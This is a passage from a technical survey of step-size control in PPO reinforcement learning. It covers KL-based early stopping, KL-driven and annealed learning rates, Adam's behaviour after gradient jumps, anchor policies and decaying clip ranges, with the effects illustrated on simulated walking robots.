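Spinning Up averages the KL estimate k1 over 4,000 time steps, while Stable-Baselines3 averages k3, which is less noisy, over only 64. If the policy is Gaussian with fixed variance and the samples are independent, both averages have a standard error of about 0.0027 at a divergence of 0.015.

Stable-Baselines3 may check 320 minibatch readings in an update, and it stops at the first high one. If the true divergence stayed at 0.01, a single minibatch would give a reading above 0.015 about 0.6% of the time, but the chance of at least one such reading in 100 independent ones would be about 45%. This is only a rough guide, because later epochs reuse the same samples and so real readings are not independent. It still suggests that the update will often end before the true divergence reaches the nominal threshold. Checking once per epoch gives fewer chances of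 a false alarm, but in the textbook's version the policy can take eight steps between checks.

An early stop can also waste data. If a program with minibatches of 64 stops after 13 gradient steps, it has used 832 of its 2,048 time steps (41%) and discards the rest. Spinning Up avoids this because each of its gradient steps uses the whole batch. The waste matters little in a fast simulator but much more on a physical robot.

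### KLE-Stop and KLE-Rollback

*An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dossa, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of early stopping. It compares ordinary PPO with KLE-Stop, which only ends the epochs early, and KLE-Rollback, which also undoes the update that triggered the stop. Both methods measure KL after each epoch, on the last minibatch, and compare it with the target itself instead of 1.5 times the target. Because they check only once per epoch, KLE-Rollback undoes a whole epoch. *Human Cognition-Inspired High-Level Decision-Making for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Dossa, 2023) describes the experiments in more detail.

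The tests covered 11 simulated robot tasks, with a maximum of 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 epochs per update. Without early stopping, the average score rose with the number of epochs up to 20, then fell at 40 and 80. On HalfCheetah with 80 epochs, the policy improved at first and then quickly got worse, while the divergence per update rose sharply. With either kind of early stopping, runs that allowed 20, 40 or 80 epochs did about as well as ordinary PPO with 10 or 20.

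Early in training, the stop typically allowed about three to seven epochs. Later it allowed more, because the program was also lowering the learning rate, so each epoch changed the policy less. The stop protected PPO from a bad choice of epoch count but did not clearly beat a good one. The averages for ordinary PPO at each epoch count come from only two random seeds. The main findings do not distinguish between the two versions, so they give no reason to prefer the rollback, despite its stricter limit.

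*Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (Mustafaoglu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall and offers an explanation. The researchers split each update into two parts. One part lies along the natural gradient, the direction that increases the surrogate objective most per unit of KL divergence. The other part increases the divergence but, to a first approximation, doesn't improve the objective. The table shows the return on Hopper and the split for the last update of training, averaged over three seeds.

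| Epochs | Return | KL relative to 2 epochs | Share of KL along the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 884 ± 304 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 4 | 2222 ± 529 | 1.6 | 22% |
| 10 | 3210 ± 193 | 2.9 | 24% |
| 20 | 1584 ± 55 | 5.3 | 21% |
| 40 | 1296 ± 292 | 10.4 | 13% |

Going from 10 epochs to 40 more than tripled the divergence, and most of the increase was in the unproductive part. In a larger test with eight seeds, quadrupling the number of epochs lowered the return on all six tasks, from 2,142 to 232 on Ant. Mustafaoglu and colleagues recommend a KL stop for this reason. But a KL stop cannot separate unproductive divergence from productive divergence, and even at the best epoch count three-quarters of the divergence was unproductive. They propose running several copies of the update on the same batch, each with a different shuffle, and combining the resulting policies so that some of the unproductive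 movement cancels.

It is less clear how carefully the threshold must be chosen. Dossa found PPO less sensitive to the target KL than to the number of epochs. Mustafaoglu and colleagues report that ordinary PPO was sensitive to both the clip range and the stopping threshold. *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* (2023), which trains policies for robots with different bodies, calls the threshold critical because a small one ended updates too soon and a large one let the policy move too far.

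### Stopping on the ratio, without clipping

Sun and colleagues removed clipping altogether. Their method, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), optimizes the unclipped surrogate objective. After each epoch, it averages |r − 1| over the samples and stops if the average exceeds 0.25.

They derive this measure from a new bound on improvement:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ [ average of r × A − C × average of |r − 1| ] / (1 − γ), where C = γ A_max / (1 − γ)

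With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 99. The old policy's advantages average to zero in every state, so the first term cannot exceed the average of |r − 1|, and the penalty is at least 99 times the gain for any update. The bound can guarantee an improvement only when γ is below 0.5, far lower than the values normally used. The bound gives a reason to monitor the average of |r − 1|, but no reason to set the threshold at 0.25. Sun and colleagues chose that value because it worked well across their tasks.

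The experiments ran for ten million time steps on each of six MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds per task. ESPO did much better than PPO and TRPO on Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d. It also did better on three harder humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robot tasks. The PPO baseline was reasonable, with a falling learning rate and the best of several clip ranges.

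The same experiments also tested PPO with both clipping and a KL stop at 0.01. The stop greatly improved PPO on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup, and kept the ratios within a much narrower range. This result is better evidence for early stopping than ESPO's own scores, because PPO kept its clip when the stop was added.

Stopping on the ratio also beat stopping on KL at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ratio rule makes the policy change more evenly across samples, but part of the gain could instead come from its limit being looser. If a Gaussian policy of constant width shifts equally in every state, an average |r − 1| of 0.25 corresponds to a KL of about 0.05, so the two limits agree. If the whole change falls in a tenth of the states, a KL of 0.05 corresponds to an average |r − 1| of only about 0.08, so the KL rule would stop an update that the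 ratio rule would let continue. In their measurements, too, the average |r − 1| was much smaller under the KL rule.

ESPO's threshold still has to be chosen carefully, because it had a large effect in trials on Ant and Humanoid with values from 0.2 to 1.0. Adding workers also narrowed ESPO's lead on Ant, where PPO with ten parallel workers beat single-worker ESPO and roughly matched ten-worker ESPO. Single-worker ESPO still beat ten-worker PPO on Humanoid and HumanoidStandup.

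### One threshold for several settings

In ordinary PPO, doubling the learning rate, doubling the number of epochs or halving the minibatch size can each move the policy further in one update, so a good value for one setting depends on the others. Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, blame this coupling for PPO's instability and for much of the difficulty of tuning it.

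Their solution is a stopping rule that compares trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions) from the previous and current policies. A single threshold on this comparison sets the effective size of each update. They also found a scaling law that relates the threshold to the number of trajectory batches collected, which reduces the tuning needed when the amount of data changes.

Comparing trajectories makes sense because small differences at each step add up. The KL divergence between two policies' distributions over whole trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so an average of 0.01 per step comes to 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000. A limit on the per-step average does not account for trajectory length.

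On continuous control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, PPO with the new rule outperformed earlier policy gradient methods. Bouftini and Benzaouia conclude that many reported improvements on PPO came largely from comparing new methods with poorly tuned PPO. If they are right, there is less reason to replace the clipped objective, and some of the evidence for rollback and quadratic penalties is weaker. Their conclusion would also support controlling the total size of the update, which those methods also try to do.

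### What a KL limit controls in theory

The convergence analysis that Su and colleagues published in October 2026 gives two separate reasons for limiting KL. It assumes that the average divergence from the previous policy stays below a budget κ at every gradient step. Its bound on the average squared gradient of the return contains an error floor that further training does not remove. Two parts of that floor depend on κ:

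drift: 8G²A² × κ × (1 + √H)²

clipping: 8G²A² × κ × (1 + 1/ε)²

Here G is the largest possible size of ∇ log π, A is the largest advantage estimate, H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the clip range. The drift term accounts for the error from training the current policy on the previous policy's trajectories, and the clipping term accounts for the error from discarding gradients.

Halving κ halves both terms. A small divergence reduces the clipping error because it keeps most ratios near 1. The average of |r − 1| is at most √(2κ), so the share of samples outside the clip range is at most √(2κ)/ε. The square of this bound is proportional to κ/ε², as is the clipping term when ε is small.

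The last factor in the clipping term is 36 for ε = 0.2 and 121 for ε = 0.1, so a narrower clip range makes the bound worse unless κ also falls. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the corresponding factor in the drift term is about 1,064, so drift dominates. Su and colleagues caution that the bound does not show how the actual error varies with ε. A third part of the floor comes from the finite batch size, and lowering κ does not reduce it.

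The usual KL stop does not satisfy the assumption behind these results, because it measures the divergence only on a batch. Su and colleagues give a rule that does. Before drawing the next minibatch, the program allows a step only if

G × (distance the weights have moved + largest possible next step) ≤ κ

This covers every minibatch the program could draw, but it is very cautious. With G = A = 1, a minimum action probability of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0003 and κ = 0.01, the largest possible step is 0.003, and the rule guarantees room for only three such steps.

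The proof still applies if the program adds an ordinary KL check, provided the check runs before the next minibatch is drawn. Stable-Baselines3 does not meet this condition because it bases the check on the minibatch it is about to use. A rollback that rejects a step after computing its gradient also falls outside the proof, because it changes which updates tend to be kept. This does not show that either method fails in practice. The analysis also assumes a critic that can represent the true values, and its small experiments did not test a KL stop.

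### Only fixed environments

None of these studies changed the environment during training. Dossa, Mustafaoglu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Bouftini and Benzaouia all used standard benchmark tasks. The proof by Su and colleagues assumes a fixed environment, as do the other convergence proofs.

A KL stop could slow adaptation to an environment shift considerably. Suppose the floor ices over and the walker has to move one motor's average torque by three standard deviations. A KL of 0.015 allows a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations per update, so the change takes at least 18 updates, or about 37,000 time steps with batches of 2,048. A stop that triggers on noisy readings would make it even slower. In programs that stop the critic too, the critic would have fewer steps to learn the new values.

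## Adjusting the learning rate

The learning rate scales every gradient step in an update, including the first, which clipping, KL penalties and early stopping cannot shorten. A training program can therefore adjust the rate based on the measured KL divergence, lowering it when the policy has moved too far and raising it when the policy has barely moved. This is common in robot learning, usually alongside clipping.

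### The KL-driven rule

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which ran 4,096 simulated robots at once, sets out the rule in its usual form, with a target KL of 0.01:

- If the divergence is more than twice the target, divide the rate by 1.5, but never go below 0.00001.
- If it is less than half the target, multiply the rate by 1.5, but never go above 0.01.
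- Otherwise leave the rate alone.

The code behind that paper became RSL-RL, a library that Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues describe in *RSL-RL* (2025) as the basis for a wide range of later robotics research. Its KL-driven schedule is on by default and starts from a rate of 0.001, according to the library's *Configuration* page. Another library, skrl, adapted its version from the older library rl_games, according to skrl's *KL Adaptive* page. The robot-learning package Rofunc (2024) contains the same code with the same default values.

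| | RSL-RL | skrl, adapted from rl_games |
|---|---|---|
| Target KL | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Cuts the rate above | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Raises the rate below | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Factor for each change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowest rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Highest rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The learning rate can vary by a factor of 1,000, between RSL-RL's floor of 0.00001 and its ceiling of 0.01. If it starts at 0.001 and every reading is above 0.02, eleven cuts bring it to 0.001/1.5¹¹ = 0.0000116, and the twelfth brings it to the floor. Going from the floor to the ceiling takes 18 raises.

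How quickly this happens depends on how often the program applies the rule. RSL-RL's defaults of five epochs and four minibatches give 20 gradient steps per update. Checking before every step could make all twelve cuts within one update, while checking after every epoch would take three updates and checking after every update would take twelve. With frequent checks, however, early readings in each update tend to raise the rate and later ones to cut it, because the divergence starts at zero and grows. *P3* (2026), a robot-learning paper, leaves the rate unchanged when the divergence is exactly zero, which at least avoids a raise before the first step.

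For small updates, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so one cut divides it by about 2.25. An update with a KL of 0.09 needs two cuts, which lower it to about 0.04 and then 0.018. The rule leaves the rate unchanged when the divergence is between half and twice the target. This range spans a factor of four, so a single change should not carry the divergence from one side of it to the other. However, like the adaptive KL penalty, the rule does not undo the steps that triggered it.

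Adjusting the learning rate by KL divergence dates back to the 2017 PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues. One of its baselines was a plain policy gradient method that adjusted Adam's step size after each batch, with a rule similar to the one for the penalty coefficient β. PPO outperformed the baselines on almost all the robot tasks, but Schulman and colleagues also adjusted PPO's own step size by KL for their showcase, in which simulated humanoids ran, steered and got up while cubes hit them. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) then used a KL-based rate for locomotion in a simulator that ran on graphics processors. KL-based rates later became standard in that setting.

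### What a low or high reading means

The rule responds to how far the policy moved, even when the cause has little to do with whether the learning rate was right. For example, the width of the action distribution affects the measured divergence. A robot policy usually becomes less random as it improves, and halving a Gaussian's standard deviation quadruples the divergence caused by the same shift in its mean. The rule then makes about two cuts to the rate to compensate. The result is a kind of automatic annealing, which fits the explanation in *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, that the rule allows free exploration early in training and restrains the policy later.

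A fixed target also allows less change per motor on a robot with more motors. *GenPO++* (2026) uses a slightly larger target on tasks with many action dimensions, because overly small updates might limit exploration too soon.

A low divergence reading is more misleading than a high one, because it may only mean that the gradients contain no useful information. Suppose the walker falls over at once whatever it does, so its advantages are mostly noise. Twenty steps in the same direction move the weights 20 step lengths, but 20 steps in random directions move them only about √20 ≈ 4.5 step lengths. If the divergence was 0.01 before, it drops to about 0.0005. The rule then raises the rate three times, to 3.4 times its old value, which brings the divergence back up to 0.0057. When useful gradients return and the steps line up again, the first update has a divergence of about 0.01 × 3.4² = 0.11,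 eleven times the target.

This argument has not been tested by experiment, and it probably overstates the effect. Minibatches from one batch share their noise, so steps in later epochs partly repeat earlier ones, and a program that checks the divergence within the update would start cutting the learning rate before the divergence reached 0.11. The basic problem remains that KL divergence measures how much the policy changes, and a policy with nothing to learn from looks the same by that measure as one whose learning rate is too low.

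### Annealing on a fixed schedule

The main alternative ignores the divergence and lowers the rate by the clock. Linear annealing sets

rate at step t = initial rate × (1 − t / total steps)

For Atari games, Schulman and colleagues annealed the learning rate from 0.00025 to zero and the clip range from 0.1 to zero. PufferAI's reinforcement learning library also anneals the learning rate to zero by default, while Stable-Baselines3 accepts any function of the remaining training progress. An annealed rate does not rise when the gradients become mostly noise. This helps near the end of training, when a good policy needs only small corrections.

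Lowering the learning rate doesn't by itself control the KL divergence. In *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020) tested PPO on six simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Annealing the learning rate linearly reduced the average divergence but left occasional spikes. Normalising the advantages removed the spikes without reducing the average. With both, returns were very good and the divergence was low on every task, but it still exceeded the target of 0.01. Only adding a penalty for exceeding the target kept the divergence within it.

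A linear schedule that ends at zero also relies on the most important learning happening early. After a fraction x of the run, the remaining learning rates sum to (1 − x)² of the run's total, which is 25% at the halfway point, 1% after 90% of the run and 0.01% after 99%. If the floor ices over 90% of the way through, the walker still has 10% of its data to come but only 1% of the summed learning rate, so even a correct advantage estimate can do little to change its policy. If the run is extended past its planned end, the extension starts from a learning rate of zero.

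A learning rate adjusted according to KL divergence does not depend on how far training has progressed, so it allows the walker to change its gait as quickly late in training as early on. But the rule doesn't detect the shift in conditions. Like stopping an update early when the KL divergence gets too high, it also limits how fast the policy responds, because large, consistent gradients after a shift would raise the divergence and make the rule cut the rate.

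The cut in learning rate may also affect the critic. RSL-RL lists one optimiser and one learning rate for both networks, so a large change in the policy also slows the critic's learning. Early stopping has the same effect in some programs. These arguments about late shifts follow from the formulas, and neither Rao and colleagues nor the robot-learning papers above report an experiment that compares the two kinds of schedule under an environment shift.

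### Tests of KL-driven rates

There is little controlled evidence for the rule, though many robot-learning projects rely on it. The clearest comparison of training with and without it is in *GenPO*, where Ding, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced PPO's Gaussian policy with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several stages. Their version of the rule doubles or halves the learning rate at each epoch. On a simulated four-legged ant in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot simulator, training converged faster and more steadily with the rule than without it. They show the comparison for this task only and say that other tasks followed similar trends.

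The result is encouraging, but it concerns an unusual policy and depends on how good the constant rate was. A carefully tuned constant rate, or an annealed one, would be a harder test. In July 2026, *P3* reported that some algorithms collapsed abruptly late in training without the adaptive rate. It calls the mechanism a critical stabiliser, but only when describing the training set-up.

Most other recent papers adopt the rule. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of legged robots, keeps the target of 0.01 but chooses a different starting rate for each type of network, from 0.00015 to 0.0015. Six adjustments would cover that range, so if the rule worked perfectly, the starting rate would hardly matter after the first few updates. Choosing it separately for each type of network suggests that researchers do not rely entirely on the rule.

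### Adam's response to a gradient jump

Both kinds of schedule set only the nominal rate. The actual step also depends on Adam. Besides its running average of recent gradients, m, Adam keeps a running average of their squares, v, for every weight. The step is

step = rate × m / √v

If the gradient has been constant for a long time, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so the step size equals the nominal learning rate. Dividing by √v makes Adam insensitive to the overall scale of the gradients, but only once both averages have adjusted to that scale. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, each step replaces a tenth of m but only a thousandth of v.

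Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what happens when the gradient has been g for a long time and suddenly becomes k times as large. After n steps with the new gradient,

m = g × [ 0.9ⁿ + k(1 − 0.9ⁿ) ]

v = g² × [ 0.999ⁿ + k²(1 − 0.999ⁿ) ]

In each line, the first term is what remains of the old gradient and the second is what has accumulated from the new one. When k is very large the old terms become negligible, g and k cancel, and

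step / rate = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The first step is 0.1/√0.001 = 3.16 times the nominal rate. The numerator then rises quickly towards 1 while the denominator is still small, so the ratio peaks at 0.718/0.109 = 6.57 on the twelfth step. After that, the ratio falls slowly as v grows. The table gives the ratio for three sizes of jump.

| Steps since the jump | Very large jump | Tenfold jump | 29% rise |
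|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.81 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 3.83 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 6.57 | 5.05 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 4.12 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.10 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

In the worst case, 20 gradient steps move a weight as far as 120 steps of nominal size. If this happened to every weight, the update's KL divergence would be roughly 36 times its usual value, and a KL-driven rule that checks once per update would detect this only after the update.

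The last column reflects a measurement by Ellis and colleagues, who trained PPO on Craftax-Classic, a survival game. They found that the gradient's overall size rose by about 29% when PPO moved to a new batch, then fell below its starting level. By the formula, even a lasting rise of 29% makes the largest step only 1.27 times the nominal rate, so ordinary batch changes in that game stay far below the worst-case factor of 6.6. A sudden change in the rewards or physics late in training, when the gradients have become small, could come closer, but Ellis and colleagues did not measure that case.

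A fall in gradient size has the opposite effect, and the effect lasts longer. If the gradients suddenly become ten times smaller, the steps shrink to about a tenth of the nominal rate within 100 steps and are still only 0.16 times that rate after 1,000, because v still reflects the earlier, larger gradients. A KL-driven rule would probably raise the rate to compensate, then have to lower it again as v fell.

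### Equal beta values and Adam-Rel

One remedy is to set β₁ = β₂, so that both averages use the same weights. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so m/√v never exceeds 1 for any gradients. This keeps steps from becoming too long after a very large jump in the gradients, but makes them too short for a while. The ratio n steps after the jump is √(1 − βⁿ), which for β = 0.99 starts at 0.1 and takes about 69 steps to reach 0.7.

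Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed in 2023 setting Adam's two decay rates, β1 and β2, to the same value to prevent policy collapse in long training runs. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* also used equal rates in a tuned version of PPO on a simulated ant. Ellis and colleagues found no gain over ordinary Adam on Craftax or on Atari games, where they used three seeds. They trained for standard lengths and measured general performance, so their result does not show whether equal rates prevent collapse in longer runs.

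Their own method, Adam-Rel, changes a different part of Adam. Both averages start at zero, so Adam enlarges them early in training, dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t counts the steps since training began. After a few thousand steps these corrections have no effect. Adam-Rel sets t back to zero whenever PPO collects a new batch, but keeps m and v. The corrections then multiply the step by

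√(1 − 0.999ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The multiplier is the inverse of the ratio for a very large jump, so the step after such a jump uses exactly the nominal rate. Without a jump, the multiplier shrinks the steps, from 0.32 of the nominal rate at the first step to 0.15 at the twelfth. Ellis and colleagues describe this as a form of learning rate annealing within each update.

PPO with Adam-Rel beat PPO with Adam on 33 of 55 Atari games, tested with ten seeds and 40 million frames per run. The two had similar results over the lower half of the scores, but at the 75th percentile Adam-Rel reached 338% of human performance and Adam reached 220%. On Craftax, with a billion steps of experience and eight seeds, Adam-Rel did better on every measure, most clearly on the two hardest achievements, collecting diamonds and eating a plant. Adam-Rel also raised the score of DQN, an algorithm that learns action values,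 from 28.8% to 65.7% of human performance on a ten-game benchmark.

Resetting Adam's moving averages, m and v, along with its step count, t, did far worse than ordinary Adam in PPO. Each update in these experiments has only 16 gradient steps, too few to rebuild the averages from nothing. The poor result is evidence against stale averages themselves being the problem, though researchers have also reset Adam to slow the decay of a network's internal features.

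The reason Adam-Rel works is less clear. Jumps in practice were small, so protection against large ones is unlikely to explain the gains. On Atari, Ellis and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.002 for Adam-Rel, eight times the 0.00025 they used for Adam. But Adam-Rel's multiplier averages about 0.18 over 16 steps without a jump, so its average step was only about 1.4 times as large as Adam's. The main difference may therefore be that Adam-Rel takes its largest steps at the start of an update, when the batch best reflects the current policy. The Adam-Rel and Adam set-ups also used different values for the advantage parameter λ (0.9 against 0.95) and the cap on the gradient's size (5.0 against 0.5), and either could account for part of the gain. Ellis and colleagues leave continuous control, which includes most robot tasks, to future work.

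### What gradient-norm clipping adds

That cap is *gradient-norm clipping*, which is separate from clipping the probability ratio. If the length of the whole gradient vector exceeds a maximum, the program scales the vector down to that length before passing it to Adam. RSL-RL's default maximum is 1.0.

With Adam, the cap on the gradient's length only limits sudden increases in that length. It doesn't limit every step, as it would with plain gradient descent, because halving all the gradients also halves √v and leaves the step unchanged. If the gradient's usual length is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.5, the gradient can grow at most fivefold, which by the formula lowers the peak from 6.6 to about 3.7 times the nominal rate. If the usual length is already above the maximum, the capped length can't increase at all. But the cap applies to the whole network, so a single layer's gradient can still grow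 many times over if that layer contributes little to the total.

Many PPO programs have a second safeguard in Adam's settings. Adam divides each step by √v plus a small constant that prevents division by zero, and reinforcement learning code often sets this constant to 0.00001 where other fields use 0.00000001. For a weight whose gradient jumps from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the larger constant reduces the step at the twelfth gradient of the new size from 6.6 to 3.4 times the nominal learning rate. It makes almost no difference to weights with much larger gradients.

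The measured benefits of the cap are small. Rao and colleagues found no significant improvement when they added a cap to a version of PPO that already annealed the rate and normalised the advantages. Ellis and colleagues cite an earlier large study in which a maximum of 0.5 helped slightly. Both results come from tasks with fixed dynamics and rewards, where large jumps are presumably rare.

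## How much policy change to allow per update

The distance that the policy travels over a whole update is a step size in its own right, distinct from the learning rate of a single gradient step. Bouftini and Benzaouia control it with a stopping threshold, whereas *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* treats each update as one long step and gives it a learning rate of its own, σ:

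new weights = old weights + σ × (weights after the last epoch − old weights)

σ scales the length of each update, and ordinary PPO sets it to 1. Widening the clip range allows longer updates but makes their direction less reliable. Raising σ can instead lengthen the more reliable updates that a narrow clip range produces. Choosing σ for each task raised scores by 5–10% over a heavily tuned PPO on the simulated robots of Brax and the puzzles of Jumanji, but brought no gain on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games.

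### Separating the anchor from the data

PPO uses the previous policy for two purposes. Dividing by its action probabilities corrects for the fact that it, and not the current policy, chose the actions in the batch. The clip or KL penalty also holds the current policy near it. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, used a different policy for each purpose. The correction needs the policy that collected the data, but the policy that restrains the update, here called the *anchor*, can be any recent one. Their clipped objective is

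L = batch average of [ (π_anchor / π_data) × min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ) ], where r = π / π_anchor

Without the clip, π_anchor cancels and leaves the plain surrogate. If π_anchor is the policy that collected the data, the formula is the ordinary PPO objective.

In their method, PPO-EWMA, the anchor is an exponentially weighted moving average of the current policy's weights. After every gradient step, the program sets

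anchor weights = β × anchor weights + (1 − β) × current weights

The average age of the weights in the anchor is 1/(1 − β) − 1 gradient steps, so β = 0.889 gives an age of 8. An older anchor restrains the policy more, because the policy must stay within the clip range of an earlier version of itself. In ordinary PPO with 320 gradient steps per update, the anchor's age climbs from 0 to 319 and averages about 160. Doubling the number of minibatches raises this average and therefore tightens the limit, perhaps unintentionally.

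To test the separation, Hilton and colleagues delayed training on each batch by a fixed number of updates in Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated video games. When one policy served both purposes, even a short delay hurt performance. With separate policies, performance barely fell until the data were about eight updates old, or more than 500,000 time steps. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the policy's speed of change matters, not its distance from the policy that collected the data. That seems slightly too strong, since performance did fall with older data, and anchoring to the data-collecting policy then helped. On fresh data, PPO-EWMA slightly outperformed PPO on all eight games not used for tuning, but it required about 30% more network computation.

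### Plateaus from too much change

Beukman and colleagues varied the size of the policy change by changing the anchor's age, and kept data collection the same. They trained a policy to move 512 randomly generated two-dimensional robots to a target position, with five seeds per setting. The success rate levelled off too low when the anchor was 8 gradient steps old, and the policy learned too slowly to converge within a billion time steps when the anchor was 4,096 steps old. An age of 256 steps avoided both problems.

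The KL divergence and the gradients both stayed large on the plateau, so the policy was still moving around a good solution without settling on it. When Beukman and colleagues took policies that had stalled with an anchor age of 16 and raised the age to 256, learning resumed at once and reached the level of runs that had used 256 from the start. Lowering the age from 256 to 16 brought good policies down to the lower plateau. Since only the anchor changed, this is strong evidence that the size of the updates caused the plateau and that the network could still learn.

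Tuning the learning rate did not rescue the runs with an anchor age of 8 at any of the five rates tested, from 0.00001 to 0.003, with or without annealing. Roughly the same rate worked best at every age. However, the effects of learning rate and anchor age are not completely separate. In Kinetix, a much larger collection of generated physics tasks, cutting the learning rate to a fifth avoided an early plateau but made training impractically slow.

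The other remedy is to collect more data per update, which reduces the noise. In the robot experiments, larger batches made it possible to use a weaker anchor or a wider clip range. Beukman and colleagues define a *data-to-divergence ratio*, the number of time steps collected per unit of KL divergence. For example, a batch of 2,048 time steps and a divergence of 0.01 give a ratio of 204,800. Performance plateaued early when the ratio was low, and learning was slow when it was high. The best ratio rose as the training budget grew from 100 million to 10 billion time steps.

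Adding parallel environments raises the ratio in both ways. It supplies more data and, if the minibatch size stays the same, adds gradient steps to each update, which makes the anchor older. In Kinetix, performance with the standard 2,048 environments plateaued within ten billion time steps and then began to decline. With 1,048,576 environments on 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion time steps. Each update in the larger run used 268 million time steps, so the run had only about 3,700 updates, compared with the 1.9 million that the standard set-up would make from the same data.

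These runs used three seeds, and the largest ones also had bigger minibatches, a learning rate four times as high, and a wider search for tasks of suitable difficulty. In checks with 8,192 environments, the wider search alone did not prevent the plateau, but an older anchor alone delayed it and improved performance. Smaller policy changes therefore explain at least part of the gain.

### The comparison with noisy gradient descent

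Beukman and colleagues arrived at these experiments by comparing PPO with a simple problem, in which gradient descent minimises the squared length of a vector of 50 numbers. Each gradient contains random noise with a typical length of 3. A step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − 2η| and adds new noise. The two effects balance when

average squared distance = 9η / (4(1 − η))

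The table applies this formula to the three step sizes that they plotted.

| Step size | Typical final distance | Initial distance left after 300 steps, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | almost none |
| 0.003 | 0.08 | 16% |

With the largest step size, the vector keeps bouncing around far from the minimum. With the smallest, it would eventually get closest, but it has not done so after 300 steps. In PPO, the policy change per update corresponds to the step size η, and the noise is the difference between what raises the objective on one batch and what would raise the true return.

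The comparison could fail in at least two ways. In the simple problem, the noise is the same whatever the step size, but in PPO a bad update also worsens the next batch. The policy may therefore end up much further from a good one than it would by just overshooting back and forth around it. The simple problem also has a slope everywhere, whereas a robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never find it through small policy changes. Beukman and colleagues tested only tasks with frequent rewards and note this limitation.

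A fast-changing policy can also be a reason to use smaller batches. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, argues that data go out of date quickly early in training, so batches should start small and grow as the policy settles. The method checks how often the preferred action has changed across 2,048 states, and collects shorter stretches of experience when it has changed often. This improved results on Atari games for PQN, an algorithm that learns action values. But an unstable policy also keeps changing its preferred actions, so in PPO the rule might shrink the batch when the policy needs more data to settle.

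### When the best policy moves

The minimum in the simple problem never moves, whereas an environment shift moves the best policy. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, analyse gradient descent towards a moving minimum. Up to a constant factor, the long-run squared distance from the minimum is at most

ησ²/μ + ( Δ/(μη) )²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, Δ is how far the minimum moves per step, and μ measures how steeply the function curves. The first term is the error from noise, which grows with the step size. The second is the error from lagging behind, which shrinks with it. The sum is smallest at

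η = ( 2Δ² / (μσ²) )^(1/3)

If the minimum moves ten times as fast, the best step is 4.6 times as large, and if the noise variance is eight times as large, the best step is half the size. No single limit on policy change suits both a long stable period and the time just after a shift, because smaller changes work better under noise but larger ones are better when the optimum has moved.

Sudden shifts, such as a floor icing over overnight, are harder to follow than gradual ones. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, bounds the total tracking error for a class of linear problems that includes estimating the values of a fixed policy. The bound depends on the sum of the target's squared movements. A target that moves 10 units in one jump adds 100 to that sum, but one that covers the same distance in 100 equal steps adds only 1.

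Choosing the best step size requires knowing in advance how noisy the observations are and how much the target moves. Khodadadian avoids this by running several estimators with different step sizes and combining them according to their accuracy. That method needs extra, unbiased observations of the target, and a robot gets no such observations of the best policy. Both analyses also assume much simpler problems than training a neural network, so they show whether to raise or lower PPO's limit but not what value to set.

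### Narrowing the clip range over time

Like the learning rate, the clip range can shrink over a run. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Decaying Clipping Range in Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared a constant clip range with one that shrinks linearly to zero and one that shrinks exponentially:

ε = ε₀ × 0.99^(100t/T)

Here ε₀ is the initial range, t is the current time step and T is the total number of time steps. The exponential range ends at 37% of its initial value. On a simulated walker, the average reward over the last 100 episodes was 985 with the constant range, 1,230 with the linear one and 1,357 with the exponential one. The differences were much smaller on the other five tasks, and on HalfCheetah the linear schedule did slightly worse than the constant range. The results include no measure of spread between runs, and the tasks never changed.

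Decaying ε, like annealing the learning rate, slows adaptation if conditions change late in training. Suppose a run has 488 updates, ε starts at 0.2, and the floor turns icy 90% of the way through. The walker now needs an action whose probability is 0.1. If that action's ratio reaches the clip limit in every update, its probability passes 0.5 in nine updates with a constant ε and in a little over 20 with the exponential schedule. With the linear schedule, ε falls from 0.02 to zero over the remaining 49 updates, and the probability reaches only about 0.16.

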